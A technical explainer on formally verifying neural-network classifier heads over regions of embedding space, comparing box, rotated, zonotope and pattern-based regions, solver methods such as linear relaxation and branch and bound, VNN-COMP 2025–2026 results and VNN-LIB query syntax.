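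A box around a whole class covers more, but it can easily include members of other classes. Casadio and colleagues remove them by shrinking the box. For each unwanted sentence inside the box, the algorithm finds the nearer of the two faces in each dimension. It counts how many wanted sentences the box would lose if each of these faces moved just past the unwanted one, then moves the face that loses the fewest. Suppose a car has the embedding (2.2, 1.4) in the running example. Moving the left face to just above 2.2 loses the truck at (2, 0.5), and moving the top face to just below 1.4 loses the truck at (4, 1.5). Either move loses a truck because every face of a minimum-to-maximum box touches at least one data point.

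Shrinking excludes only the unwanted sentences in the dataset. Since the face stops right next to the unwanted sentence, slight rewordings of it may remain inside the region. If the network classifies those correctly, they are counterexamples and the region can never pass verification, as Casadio and colleagues point out.

They also split the class into clusters and draw a box around each. They use k-means, which needs the number of clusters in advance, and tried 50, 100, 200 and 250. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, draw boxes around the embeddings of toxic texts in classifiers meant to block them. They use HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups by itself once the user sets a minimum group size. Smaller boxes contain less empty space, but each has fewer points to determine its bounds.

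### Turning the box and changing its shape

The trucks in the running example lie along a slanted line, so a slanted box fits them much better. One can rotate the data until its main directions match the axes, draw an ordinary box, and keep the rotation as part of the region. Casadio and colleagues find the rotation by singular value decomposition. If X is the matrix with one embedding per row, the decomposition is

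X = UΣVᵀ,

where the columns of V are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the data's total squared length lies along them. The rotated data is XV, and the region is the box H(XV). The rotation introduces no error into the check, as Kezins and colleagues show, because rotating the head's weights in the same way leaves every score unchanged.

For the three trucks, the best direction is (2, 1). A box along this direction needs a length of 2.24 and no width. Giving it a width of 0.2 to allow for some variation makes its area 0.45, and it still excludes the corner (2, 1.5).

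The formula as written doesn't quite find this direction, because it measures squared length from the origin. It gives the directions of greatest variance only if one first subtracts the mean from every row. Without that step, the first direction for the trucks is 19° from the horizontal instead of 27°. The box is then 2.22 long and 0.29 wide, and its area is still less than a third of the unrotated box's.

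The rotation should also come from many more points than there are dimensions. Seven sentences span at most seven directions, so a box rotated to fit only them would be flat in the other 23 dimensions and exclude almost every new rewording.

| Region for the three trucks | Bounds | Area | Trucks inside | Contains (2, 1.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-cube around (3, 1), ε = 0.25 | [2.75, 3.25] × [0.75, 1.25] | 0.25 | 1 | no |
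| Minimum to maximum | [2, 4] × [0.5, 1.5] | 2.00 | 3 | yes |
| Mean ± 0.25σ | [2.80, 3.20] × [0.90, 1.10] | 0.08 | 1 | no |
| Mean ± σ | [2.18, 3.82] × [0.59, 1.41] | 1.33 | 1 | no |
| Mean ± 2σ | [1.37, 4.63] × [0.18, 1.82] | 5.33 | 3 | yes |
| Turned box, centre (3, 1) | 2.24 along (2, 1), 0.2 across | 0.45 | 3 | no |

The tightest convex region around a set of points is their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages

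λ_1w_1 + … + λ_pw_p, with every λ_i ≥ 0 and λ_1 + … + λ_p = 1.

For the three trucks, the convex hull is the line segment from (2, 0.5) to (4, 1.5). Casadio and colleagues call the hull the ideal shape but rule it out because constructing it takes too much computation. For p points in m dimensions, it takes on the order of p^(m/2) steps. That is nearly five trillion steps for seven sentences in 30 dimensions, and for 2,000 images in 512 dimensions the number of steps has 846 digits.

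A solver for linear constraints doesn't need to find the hull's faces. It can treat the weights λ_i as unknowns and work with the averages directly. For ResNet18, though, a proof over the hull would establish nothing that one couldn't learn by evaluating the predicate on each image. The boundaries between its classes are flat, so if every data point is a predicted truck, every average of them is one too. Strength predicates also have flat boundaries, so if wheels > ears holds at every data point, it holds throughout the hull. A proof over a box establishes more, but only about points outside the hull, such as (2, 1.5). Checking only the data points is not enough for the sentence classifiers of Casadio and colleagues, whose heads have a hidden layer and therefore curved or bent boundaries.

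Zonotopes are a compromise between boxes and hulls. A zonotope has a centre c and generators g_1, …, g_p, and consists of the points

c + λ_1g_1 + … + λ_pg_p, with every λ_i between −1 and 1.

The turned box in the table is a zonotope with centre (3, 1), a long generator (1, 0.5) and a short one at right angles to it. A zonotope with more generators than dimensions can have more faces than a box and fit the data more closely. Building a zonotope takes on the order of m·p steps, compared with m for a box with known bounds. Casadio and colleagues still used boxes in most of their experiments because few leading verifiers support zonotopes.

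Kezins and colleagues also try a description without hard edges, a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions:

p(w) = π_1 N(w; μ_1, Σ_1) + … + π_K N(w; μ_K, Σ_K).

The covariance matrices Σ_k record how dimensions vary together, so the mixture gives little weight to a corner like (2, 1.5). But for the 4,096-dimensional embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B, one such matrix has 8.4 million separate entries, and the researchers had 10,000 texts. With more than one component, they had to use diagonal matrices, which ignore correlations just as an unrotated box does. A mixture also gives the probability that the classifier is right about an embedding drawn from the fitted distribution, rather than a proof for every point. How well that probability describes real embeddings depends on how closely the distribution fits them.

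### The cost of dimension

We can bound the probability that a new input falls outside a minimum-to-maximum box in any single dimension without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. The bound requires only that the N observed inputs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the N + 1 inputs is equally likely. Each input then has the same chance of being the largest in that dimension, so the new one exceeds all the others with probability at most 1/(N + 1). The same bound applies to its being the smallest, so it falls outside the observed range with probability at most 2/(N + 1).

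This agrees with a theorem that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem for a related purpose. By this theorem, after N samples, there is a probability of at least 1 − R^N that at least a fraction R of all further samples stay above the observed minimum. Averaging over R gives an expected share of at most 1/(N + 1) below the minimum.

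With d dimensions there are d ranges to leave, and the probabilities add up in the worst case:

probability of landing inside the box ≥ 1 − 2d/(N + 1).

RIVAL10 has about 2,000 training images per class, and ResNet18's embeddings have 512 dimensions. The guaranteed chance that a new truck falls inside the box is then 1 − 1,024/2,001, or about 0.49. So a box around 2,000 trucks may miss about half of all new trucks, even though it is as wide as the data in every dimension. A 99% guarantee would require about 102,400 images of trucks, four times as many images as RIVAL10 has for all ten classes. For the three trucks in the running example, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee.

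The 0.49 is a lower limit. The chance would be 0.60 if the dimensions were independent and 0.999 if they all rose and fell together. Measurements by Kezins and colleagues suggest that the lower limit can be realistic. They drew a single rotated box around 9,900 toxic texts and tested it on 100 others. For GPT-2, whose standard version has 768 dimensions, the formula guarantees 84%, and the box caught 83%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it guarantees only 17%, and the box caught 23%. The GPT-2 result is slightly below the guarantee, which could be chance with 100 texts. It could also be because they fitted the rotation to the same 9,900 texts, so the new texts were no longer strictly exchangeable with them. Kezins and colleagues attribute Llama's low figure to the model spreading harmful content over a wide area, though they also list dimensionality as a limitation. The formula suggests that the number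 of dimensions alone could explain the low figure.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption. ResNet18's encoder was trained on ImageNet, the source of RIVAL10's photographs, so the images used to set the bounds may be more typical for the encoder than images from a road camera.

The box misses some real inputs and also contains many points unlike any of them. A circle covers 79% of the square around it, but in 30 dimensions a ball covers only about two parts in 100 trillion of the cube around it. The rest of the volume is towards the corners. Enlarging the box to include more trucks mostly adds this kind of space. In 512 dimensions, lengthening every side by 10% multiplies the volume by about 10²¹.

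Volumes give a poor impression of how regions compare in high dimensions. Casadio and colleagues report that their word-level boxes together fill about 6 × 10⁻²³ per cent of the box around all the training sentences. But a cube with the volume of an average word-level box has sides of 0.10, compared with 0.72 for a cube with the volume of the training box. A single box is therefore about a seventh as wide as the whole dataset in a typical dimension.

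### Activation patterns

Instead of drawing a shape around embeddings, one can let the network's own neurons mark out the region. The activation patterns of Geng and colleagues do this for networks with ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z) and so are either on (positive) or off (zero). A pattern is a pair (A, D) of disjoint sets of neurons, and its region is

R = {x : every neuron in A is on and every neuron in D is off for input x}.

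The neurons outside A and D may be active or inactive. For a single layer, the region is again a kind of box, in which the neurons in D are zero and the others have no upper limit. But the patterns cover all hidden layers, so the verifier has to encode those layers too, and the region consists of pixel vectors. Each point in it is therefore a possible input to the network, although most are not meaningful pictures. The region can also have a far more irregular shape than a box.

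Each pattern is built from the training images of one class. A contains the neurons that are on for at least a fraction δ of these images, and D contains those that are on for at most 1 − δ of them. If a neuron is on for 995 of 1,000 images, the pattern for δ = 0.99 requires it to be on, while the pattern for δ = 1 leaves it free. Lowering δ therefore adds requirements and makes the region smaller. For the digit 1 in MNIST, 99% of the test images follow the pattern for δ = 1, 84% for δ = 0.99, 40% for δ = 0.95 and 11% for δ = 0.90.

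The largest of these regions, the one for δ = 1, is too large because it contains eight images of other digits. Marabou also found inputs in it that the network does not classify as a 1. At δ = 0.99, no test image of another digit follows the pattern, and Marabou proved that the network classifies every input in the region as a 1. It also proved that no input can follow the δ = 0.99 patterns of two different digits.

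A pattern can also restrict an ordinary ε-ball to the points that follow it. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST images with known counterexamples in the ball at the competition's settings. With the pattern for δ = 0.99 added, Marabou proved robustness for all seven at ε = 0.05 and for six at ε = 0.3. The counterexamples still exist and an attacker can still use them, but they are outside the restricted region because they break the pattern. Anyone who relies on such a proof must therefore also check that each input follows the pattern.

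Many of the neurons in a pattern are unnecessary for the proof, and each one makes the region smaller. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, look for minimal patterns, where removing any neurons makes the proof fail. A network can have several of these, of different sizes. Their basic algorithm, Coarsen, removes one neuron at a time, calls the verifier, and puts the neuron back if the proof fails, so it needs up to one call per neuron. StochCoarsen removes random groups of neurons at once. If s is the size of the minimal pattern, it keeps each neuron with probability e^(−1/s) and needs on the order of s·log n calls for n neurons.

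OptAdvPrune starts from adversarial examples instead. An adversarial example must differ from a valid pattern in at least one neuron, since otherwise it would lie in the region. The algorithm keeps all neurons on which the two differ, releases the rest, and calls the verifier only at the end. The results for the digit 0, on a network with four layers of 256 neurons, show the gain from each method.

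| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Verifier calls | Test images that follow it | Estimated volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pattern, δ = 0.99 | 751 | 1 | 71.5% | 1 |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.8% | 10⁸ |
| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.0% | 10⁵ |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.3% | 10² |

Coarsen's pattern covers nearly every test image of the digit. The starting pattern covers a smaller share here than in the earlier paper, where 79% of the test zeros followed the pattern for the same δ. The volumes are rough estimates from a box around a central training image. Because an MNIST image has 784 dimensions, a box with 10⁸ times the volume has sides only 2.4% longer. The patterns may not be strictly minimal, because Geng and colleagues keep a neuron whenever the verifier takes more than five minutes.

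Those verifier calls limit the method to small networks. For VGG-19, with 8,192 neurons in the layers considered, Geng and colleagues could only estimate patterns with OptAdvPrune, not verify them. On average, each pattern covered about 40% of the training images of its class. All the adversarial examples they generated from those images broke the pattern, which is encouraging but does not prove that every adversarial example would.

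One can also derive the region from the property itself, by searching for the inputs on which the network satisfies it, called the property's preimage. Marzari and colleagues approximate the preimage with boxes. They sample inputs, train decision trees to separate those that satisfy the property from those that don't, and take the leaves without violations as candidate boxes. They then draw about 1,400 new points from each box and keep the box only if all of them satisfy the property. By Wilks's theorem, they can then be 99.9% confident that the property holds on at least 99.5% of the box's volume, which is weaker than a proof. A box for the answer "truck" would show where the network gives that answer, even if no truck has an embedding there. Marzari and colleagues tested the method on aircraft and control tasks. They left out image datasets because individual pixels have too little meaning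 for such boxes to be useful.

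## Computing the check

Checking a property means deciding whether it holds at every point of the chosen region. For a head with a single linear layer, like ResNet18's, this is a small optimisation problem that a standard solver solves in seconds. For a head with hidden layers, the time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Leaving out the encoder

Mangal and colleagues justify checking the head alone with a theorem. Let B be a set of images, and let enc(B) be the set of their embeddings, {enc(x) : x in B}. Then for every Conspec specification e,

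(f, rep, B) ⊨ e if and only if (head, rep′, enc(B)) ⊨ e.

Here rep′ measures concepts directly on an embedding, so rep(con)(x) = rep′(con)(enc(x)). For ResNet18, rep′(con)(w) is cos(Mw + d, v_con).

The proof shows that a formula e has the same truth value at an image x as at its embedding enc(x). For predict(c), the head receives the same vector in both cases, so it returns the same class. A strength predicate compares the same two concept numbers in both cases. Negating formulas or combining them with "and" or "or" preserves this agreement, so it holds for every formula in the language. Therefore, if an image x in B is a counterexample, so is enc(x) in enc(B). Conversely, a counterexample in enc(B) gives one in B, because every embedding in enc(B) comes from at least one image in B.

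Mangal and colleagues point out that the theorem holds wherever one cuts the network into encoder and head, as long as the concept numbers depend on the image only through the output of the layer at the cut. An earlier cut leaves more layers in the head and makes the check harder.

The theorem concerns the exact set enc(B), but in practice the solver receives a box R. A proof over R covers every image in B only if R contains enc(B).

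### Writing the constraints

Take the property predict(c) ⇒ con1 > con2. A counterexample must satisfy its negation,

predict(c) ∧ ¬(con1 > con2),

so the solver looks for an embedding w that satisfies four sets of constraints:

- box: l_i ≤ w_i ≤ u_i for every dimension i
- class: (a_c − a_k) · w + b_c − b_k ≥ 0 for every other class k
- map: z = Mw + d
- violation: cos(z, q_2) ≥ cos(z, q_1)

In the class constraints, a_c is the row of the head's weight matrix that produces the score of class c, and b_c is the bias of that score. As before, q_1 and q_2 are the concept vectors scaled to length 1.

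The first three sets are linear in w and z. The fourth becomes linear too, because the length of z cancels from both sides as before:

z · q_2 ≥ z · q_1.

The remaining problem is a linear program, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time. For ResNet18, it has 512 intervals, nine class inequalities, 512 equations for the map and one inequality for the violation. Mangal and colleagues used the solver SCIP, which took at most a few seconds per specification.

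If the property fails, a bare counterexample doesn't show how badly. Mangal and colleagues therefore added a slack variable ε to the last constraint and asked the solver for its largest possible value:

maximise ε subject to z · (q_2 − q_1) ≥ ε and the other constraints.

If the maximum is positive, it is the size of the worst violation in the region. If it is negative, the property holds, and its absolute value is the smallest lead that con1 has over con2. If it is zero, the two concepts are equally strong somewhere, which violates the strict inequality con1 > con2. If the constraints have no solution, the head predicts c nowhere in the region and the property holds trivially.

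Some properties cannot be checked with a single linear program. In the five-class example, one rule requires metallic objects with wheels and no ears to be classified as trucks or cars, so it fails if cat, dog or bird scores highest. A verifier can solve a separate linear program for each of these three classes, or use an integer program in which variables restricted to 0 and 1 select the highest-scoring class.

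### The running example, solved

The three trucks at (2, 0.5), (3, 1) and (4, 1.5) need a head and two concepts. Let the truck score be w_1 and the car score w_2, so the head predicts "truck" where w_1 > w_2. Let the direction of wheels be (1, 0) and that of ears (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. To keep the example small, suppose that the embeddings are already in CLIP's space, so z = w. Then wheels > ears means

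w · ((1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8)) = 0.4w_1 − 0.8w_2 > 0.

The expression equals 0.4 at each of the three trucks, so all of them satisfy the property predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears.

In the minimum-to-maximum box [2, 4] × [0.5, 1.5], the expression is smallest at the corner (2, 1.5), where w_1 is smallest and w_2 is largest. Its value there is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. The head predicts "truck" at this corner, since 2 > 1.5, so the corner is a counterexample and ε is 0.4. None of the trucks has this combination of values.

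For the boxes of mean ± γσ, the value at the worst corner is 0.4 − 0.653γ. The property holds with a margin of 0.237 at γ = 0.25 and fails by 0.253 at γ = 1. It stops holding at γ = 0.61, but the box contains all three trucks only from γ = 1.22, so no box of this kind both contains the trucks and satisfies the property. At γ = 1.22, the box coincides with the minimum-to-maximum box.

At γ = 2 the formula gives −0.906, at the corner (1.37, 1.82). This corner isn't a counterexample, because the head predicts "car" there and the class constraint w_1 ≥ w_2 excludes it. The worst remaining point is (1.82, 1.82), where the property fails by 0.727. This point is a tie, so Conspec would count it as neither class, but points just to its right count as trucks and violate the property by almost as much.

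| Region | Worst point | 0.4w_1 − 0.8w_2 there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three trucks only | any of them | 0.400 | holds |
| Minimum to maximum | (2, 1.5) | −0.400 | fails |
| Mean ± 0.25σ | (2.80, 1.10) | 0.237 | proved |
| Mean ± σ | (2.18, 1.41) | −0.253 | fails |
| Mean ± 2σ | (1.82, 1.82) | −0.727 | fails |
| Box along the trucks, half-width 0.2 | its whole upper edge | 0.221 | proved |

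The box in the last row follows the line through the trucks and extends 0.2 to either side of it. Moving along this line doesn't change the expression, and moving a distance t away from the line changes the expression by at most 0.894t, which is 0.179 at t = 0.2. So the property holds with a margin of 0.4 − 0.179 = 0.221. It would still hold for half-widths up to 0.447.

Because the length of z was cancelled, ε is the difference between the two cosine similarities multiplied by that length. At (2, 1.5), the cosine similarity is 0.80 for wheels and 0.96 for ears, and the embedding's length is 2.5, so ε is 0.16 × 2.5 = 0.4. Maximising ε therefore favours long embeddings. At γ = 2, every point with w_1 = w_2 has the same two cosines, and the solver returned (1.82, 1.82) only because it is the longest of these points in the box. Mangal and colleagues suggest checking a soft version of the strength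 predicate that tolerates small violations. A fixed tolerance on ε would be stricter for long embeddings than for short ones, so a tolerance on the difference between the cosines seems more sensible.

### A closed form for one linear score

A single linear score over a box doesn't need a solver. Each term a_iw_i depends on one coordinate only, so one can choose the worse bound in every dimension separately:

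minimum of a · w + b over the box = b + Σ_i min(a_i l_i, a_i u_i).

For the minimum-to-maximum box, this gives min(0.8, 1.6) + min(−0.4, −1.2) = −0.4, as before. The computation time grows linearly with the number of dimensions.

Kezins and colleagues use this formula for classifiers that block toxic text. Each head applies the sigmoid to a single score and classifies a text as toxic if the result exceeds a threshold τ. The sigmoid is increasing, so its minimum over the box occurs where the score is smallest. If that minimum exceeds τ, the head classifies every embedding in the box as toxic. Otherwise, the corner with the lowest score is a counterexample. The same formula works for a rotated box after rotating the weights.

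Properties of the form predict(c) ⇒ con1 > con2 combine several linear scores, and the formula can decide them only in some cases. If the minimum of z · (q_1 − q_2) over the box is positive, the property holds whatever the head predicts. If the minimum is negative and the head predicts c at the corner where it occurs, the property fails. If the head predicts another class at that corner, as at γ = 2, deciding the property requires solving the linear program.

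The formula also explains why properties fail so easily on high-dimensional boxes. Write m for the centre of the box and r_i for half its width in dimension i. The minimum is then

a · m + b − Σ_i |a_i| r_i,

so every dimension lowers it a little further. Suppose that a box has 512 dimensions and the same half-width r in each, and that a has length 1 and equally large entries. The worst corner lowers the score by √512 · r, or about 22.6r, but a corner chosen at random typically changes it by only about r. If the score at the centre is 5r, fewer than one corner in a million fails, yet the verifier correctly reports that the property is false.

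### Bounds for heads with hidden layers

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the sentence classifiers of the safeNLP benchmark, whose heads have 30 inputs, a hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and two outputs. With each neuron fixed as on or off, such a head is linear and a linear program can check it. But 128 neurons have up to 2¹²⁸ on-off patterns, or about 3 × 10³⁸, so verifiers begin by computing a single lower bound on the margin that holds for every pattern.

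Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, give an example with two inputs and two ReLU neurons that is small enough to follow by hand. The input region is a square, and two numbers β_1 and β_2, each between −1 and 1, fix the position in it. The linear layer computes

h_1 = 1 + 0.5β_1 − 0.5β_2 and h_2 = 0.5β_1 + 0.5β_2,

and the ReLU neurons output y_1 = max(0, h_1) and y_2 = max(0, h_2). Suppose that y_1 and y_2 are the scores of two classes. The smallest value of the margin y_1 − y_2 on the square is exactly 0.

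Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, computes a range for every neuron. Here h_1 lies between 0 and 2 and h_2 between −1 and 1, so y_1 lies between 0 and 2 and y_2 between 0 and 1. The resulting lower bound on the margin is 0 − 1 = −1. This bound is too low, because h_1 = 0 requires β_1 = −1 and β_2 = 1, while h_2 = 1 requires β_1 = β_2 = 1, so the two can't occur together. The method misses this because it bounds each neuron separately, ignoring that both depend on the same inputs.

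Zonotopes keep this information by carrying the formulas in β_1 and β_2 through the network. A linear layer transforms a zonotope exactly. The first ReLU changes nothing either, since h_1 is never negative. The second neuron is unstable, which means that its input can have either sign. For h between −1 and 1, max(0, h) lies between 0.5h and 0.5h + 0.5, so Koller and colleagues replace y_2 with

0.5h_2 + 0.25 + 0.25β_3,

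where β_3 is a new number between −1 and 1 that covers the error. The margin becomes

y_1 − y_2 = 0.75 + 0.25β_1 − 0.75β_2 − 0.25β_3 ≥ 0.75 − 1.25 = −0.5.

For a neuron whose input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the slope is u/(u − l) and the error lies between 0 and −lu/(u − l).

The rest of the head determines which method is good enough. If it adds 0.75 to the margin, the zonotope bound becomes 0.25, which proves the property, while the interval bound becomes −0.25, which leaves it undecided. If it adds only 0.25, neither method succeeds, although the property is true. Each further layer of unstable neurons adds error. Kezins and colleagues cite this as a reason not to verify whole language models, because bounds on a deep transformer become too loose to be informative.

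### Linear relaxation

α,β-CROWN encloses an unstable neuron between two straight lines instead of adding a new variable:

αh ≤ max(0, h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The method starts from the formula for the margin and moves backwards through the layers. It replaces each neuron with its lower line where the neuron raises the margin and with its upper line where the neuron reduces it, so the result remains a lower bound. This leaves one linear function of the input, and the closed form gives its minimum over the box. In the example of Koller and colleagues, this bound is again −0.5.

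Every α gives a valid bound, but some bounds are much tighter than others. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build networks from pairs of neurons that receive the same signal s with different biases. Take the pair

max(0, s + 0.5) − max(0, s − 0.5), with s between −1 and 1.

The true value is never negative, because the first neuron always receives the larger input. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.5. Linear relaxation gives the same bound with α = 0 or α = 1, but −0.125 with α = 0.25. α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α by gradient ascent, for all neurons in parallel on a graphics processor.

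### Branch and bound

If the bound is too loose, the verifier can split the problem into parts and bound each separately. In the two-neuron example, it can split on the sign of h_2. Where h_2 ≤ 0, y_2 is 0 and the margin equals y_1, which is at least 0. Where h_2 ≥ 0, y_2 equals h_2 and the margin simplifies to 1 − β_2, which is also at least 0. Both bounds are now exact, so the property holds even if the head adds only 0.25. In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every part, found a counterexample in one of them or run out of time.

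A condition such as h_2 ≥ 0 restricts which inputs are possible. α,β-CROWN uses multipliers, the β in its name, to include these conditions in the bound. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tool also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of neuron values.

Splitting on neurons ends after at most 2ⁿ parts for n ReLU neurons. The alternative is to split the input box. PyRAT, a verifier based on zonotopes, splits the input for small problems and the neurons for larger ReLU networks, because halving every side of a box produces 32 parts in five dimensions, about a billion in 30 and about 10¹⁵⁴ in 512.

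Splitting a box may also never end. VERAPAK, for example, is a verifier designed to sort a whole region into safe and unsafe parts. However small the parts become, some part always crosses the boundary between the two, and a naive program would go on dividing it forever. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) modelled VERAPAK's splitting procedure in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A fixed budget limits the splitting, and they proved that the loop therefore stops even if every attempt to verify a part returns "unknown", although the program may then end without a verdict.

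Koller and colleagues reduce the number of parts by discarding inputs known to be safe. Suppose an output is unsafe if y_1 ≥ 1.5. Since y_1 = 1 + 0.5β_1 − 0.5β_2, this requires β_1 − β_2 ≥ 1, which holds on only an eighth of the square. The verifier can discard the other seven eighths, compute tighter bounds on the remaining part, and repeat the step.

### Integer programming and SMT

Integer programming gives the search to a general-purpose solver. A variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, records whether a neuron is on. For a neuron with input h between l < 0 and u > 0, the constraints

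y ≥ 0, y ≥ h, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ h − l(1 − δ)

force y to equal max(0, h). With δ = 0 they leave only y = 0, and with δ = 1 only y = h. The whole head, the class constraints and the concept constraints then form one exact problem, in which one can still maximise ε. The solver also uses branch and bound, over the values of δ. α,β-CROWN uses this encoding for smaller networks and computes tight values for l and u first, because loose ones slow the solver down.

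SMT solvers combine logical search with a procedure for checking arithmetic. NeuralSAT, for example, treats the state of each neuron as a true-or-false variable. It chooses states for some neurons, then uses bounds to check whether any input in the region could produce those states and violate the property. If none could, it adds a logical rule that excludes that combination of states. The rule also applies in other branches of the search, so it can eliminate parts of many of them.

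### What makes a query hard

Koller and colleagues recall that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks and undecidable for neural networks in general. NP-completeness means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm always finds one in polynomial time.

The SAT ReLU benchmark in the competition illustrates why. It converts logical formulas of a classic NP-complete type, 3-SAT, into networks with one hidden layer. Consider the clause "x_1 or not x_2 or x_3", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron

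max(0, 1 − x_1 − (1 − x_2) − x_3)

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Adding up one such neuron per clause shows whether any clause is false. Two more neurons per variable can compute x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is 0 only if x is 0 or 1, and so exclude values in between. An input that makes both sums 0 exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network with one hidden layer would therefore also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly. The sentence classifiers in safeNLP have only one hidden layer too, so their small depth doesn't protect them from the worst case.

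Most queries are much easier than the worst case, and size alone poorly predicts which ones are hard. Troxell and colleagues separate several causes of difficulty by constructing networks whose robustness they can prove by hand. One cause is a thin margin, which they create by using integer programming to compute the exact distance to the nearest input with a different class, then setting ε just below it. The property is true, but any looseness in the bound prevents a proof.

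Another cause is that neurons depend on each other. For x between −1 and 1, the inputs x + 0.5 and −x + 0.5 can each be negative, but never both, because they add up to 1. The larger of the two outputs is therefore always at least 0.5. A verifier that bounds the neurons separately can only show that it is at least 0.

Such errors take many splits to remove when they are spread over many neurons. Suppose a class score is 0.025 plus the average of many pairs like max(0, s + 0.5) − max(0, s − 0.5), each with its own s, and the rival class scores 0. The margin is at least 0.025, but the relaxation with the best α gives a lower bound of −0.1. Resolving one pair removes only that pair's share of the error, so branch and bound has to resolve more than 80% of the pairs before the bound becomes positive, and each split can double the number of parts.

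The number of corners and the depth of the network also make the check difficult. In one construction, the worst point of a box is always a corner, so checking the corners would be enough, but a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ of them, and the relaxation is loose near the centre. Another construction maps the entire region to a single point and feeds that point into an arbitrarily large network. The output is constant across the region, but the verifier still has to process every layer.

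Because Troxell and colleagues know the right answers in advance, they can also test whether verifiers are correct. They found an implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular tools.

### The verification competition

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on the same queries and on hardware of equal cost. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, gains none for an undecided query, and loses 150 for an incorrect answer. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The main track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the highest possible totals were 1,600 and 2,400.

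| Tool | Main method | Score 2025 | Score 2026 | Queries solved in 2026 (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear relaxation, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | zonotopes, linear relaxation, integer programming, branch and bound | did not enter | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
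| NNV | star sets | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | zonotopes with input refinement | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| SuperSimple | attack, then linear relaxation without splitting | did not enter | 665.3 | 1,551 |

Star sets resemble zonotopes but allow linear constraints on the coefficients. They can therefore describe a set more exactly, but this takes more computation. Six other tools took part in 2026, with scores from 0 to 1,000.5.

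α,β-CROWN won in both years with about 98% of the possible points. In 2026 it solved 94% of the queries, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, is new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it is one of five tools for which the organisers recorded no incorrect result.

SuperSimple's results suggest how much splitting contributes. It first attacks the network to find a counterexample, then computes linear bounds once, without splitting the problem. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Part of the difference may be due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

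safeNLP is the benchmark most relevant to embeddings. For each of its 1,080 queries, a verifier has 20 seconds to decide whether a head assigns the positive class to every point in one sentence's box. These queries make up almost a third of the 2026 main track but only a twenty-fourth of the score, because all benchmarks count equally.

The competition also includes complete image networks, the largest of which is VGG16 with 138 million parameters. But the two vision transformers in its ViT benchmark have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The CLIP model that Mangal and colleagues analysed has a vision transformer about a thousand times larger as its image encoder. Leaving out the encoder is probably necessary when verifying a model of that kind.

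Counterexamples are easier to trust than UNSAT answers, which mean that no counterexample exists. The competition's organisers run the network on each counterexample, and since 2026 they have rejected inputs that lie even slightly outside the region. An UNSAT answer usually comes without evidence and counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. It isn't always based on a proof, because for larger networks NNV can fall back on a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Ladner and colleagues list independently checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

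### What a query can express

Verifiers read their queries in VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 allowed only one network with one input and one output, and had no precise grammar, so different tools accepted slightly different files. On 14 December 2025, Daggitt announced version 2.0, which has a formal grammar and semantics (*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, 2025).

A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, not the property itself. After a line with the version number, the running example with the minimum-to-maximum box looks like this:

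```
(declare-network head
  (declare-input W real [1,2])
  (declare-output S real [1,2]))
(assert (>= W[0,0] 2.0))
(assert (<= W[0,0] 4.0))
(assert (>= W[0,1] 0.5))
(assert (<= W[0,1] 1.5))
(assert (>= S[0,0] S[0,1]))
(assert (>= (* 0.8 W[0,1]) (* 0.4 W[0,0])))
```

The first four assertions describe the box. The fifth requires the truck score to be at least as high as the car score, and the sixth requires ears to be at least as strong as wheels. The point (2, 1.5) satisfies all six, so the answer is SAT. Because the variables have type "real", the check ignores the rounding errors of the deployed network.

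The language has no division or square root, so the user has to cancel the length of z before writing the query or build the cosine into the network file. It also has no command for maximising a quantity, so finding the largest ε would require a series of queries, each with a different fixed value.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* explains that a query can now also name a hidden layer and constrain its values. One could therefore state a concept property over the complete network. The query would bound the pixels, declare the embedding as a hidden variable and apply the strength predicate to it. The verifier would then work with the embeddings those pixels produce instead of a box drawn around a sample, but it would also have to handle the encoder.

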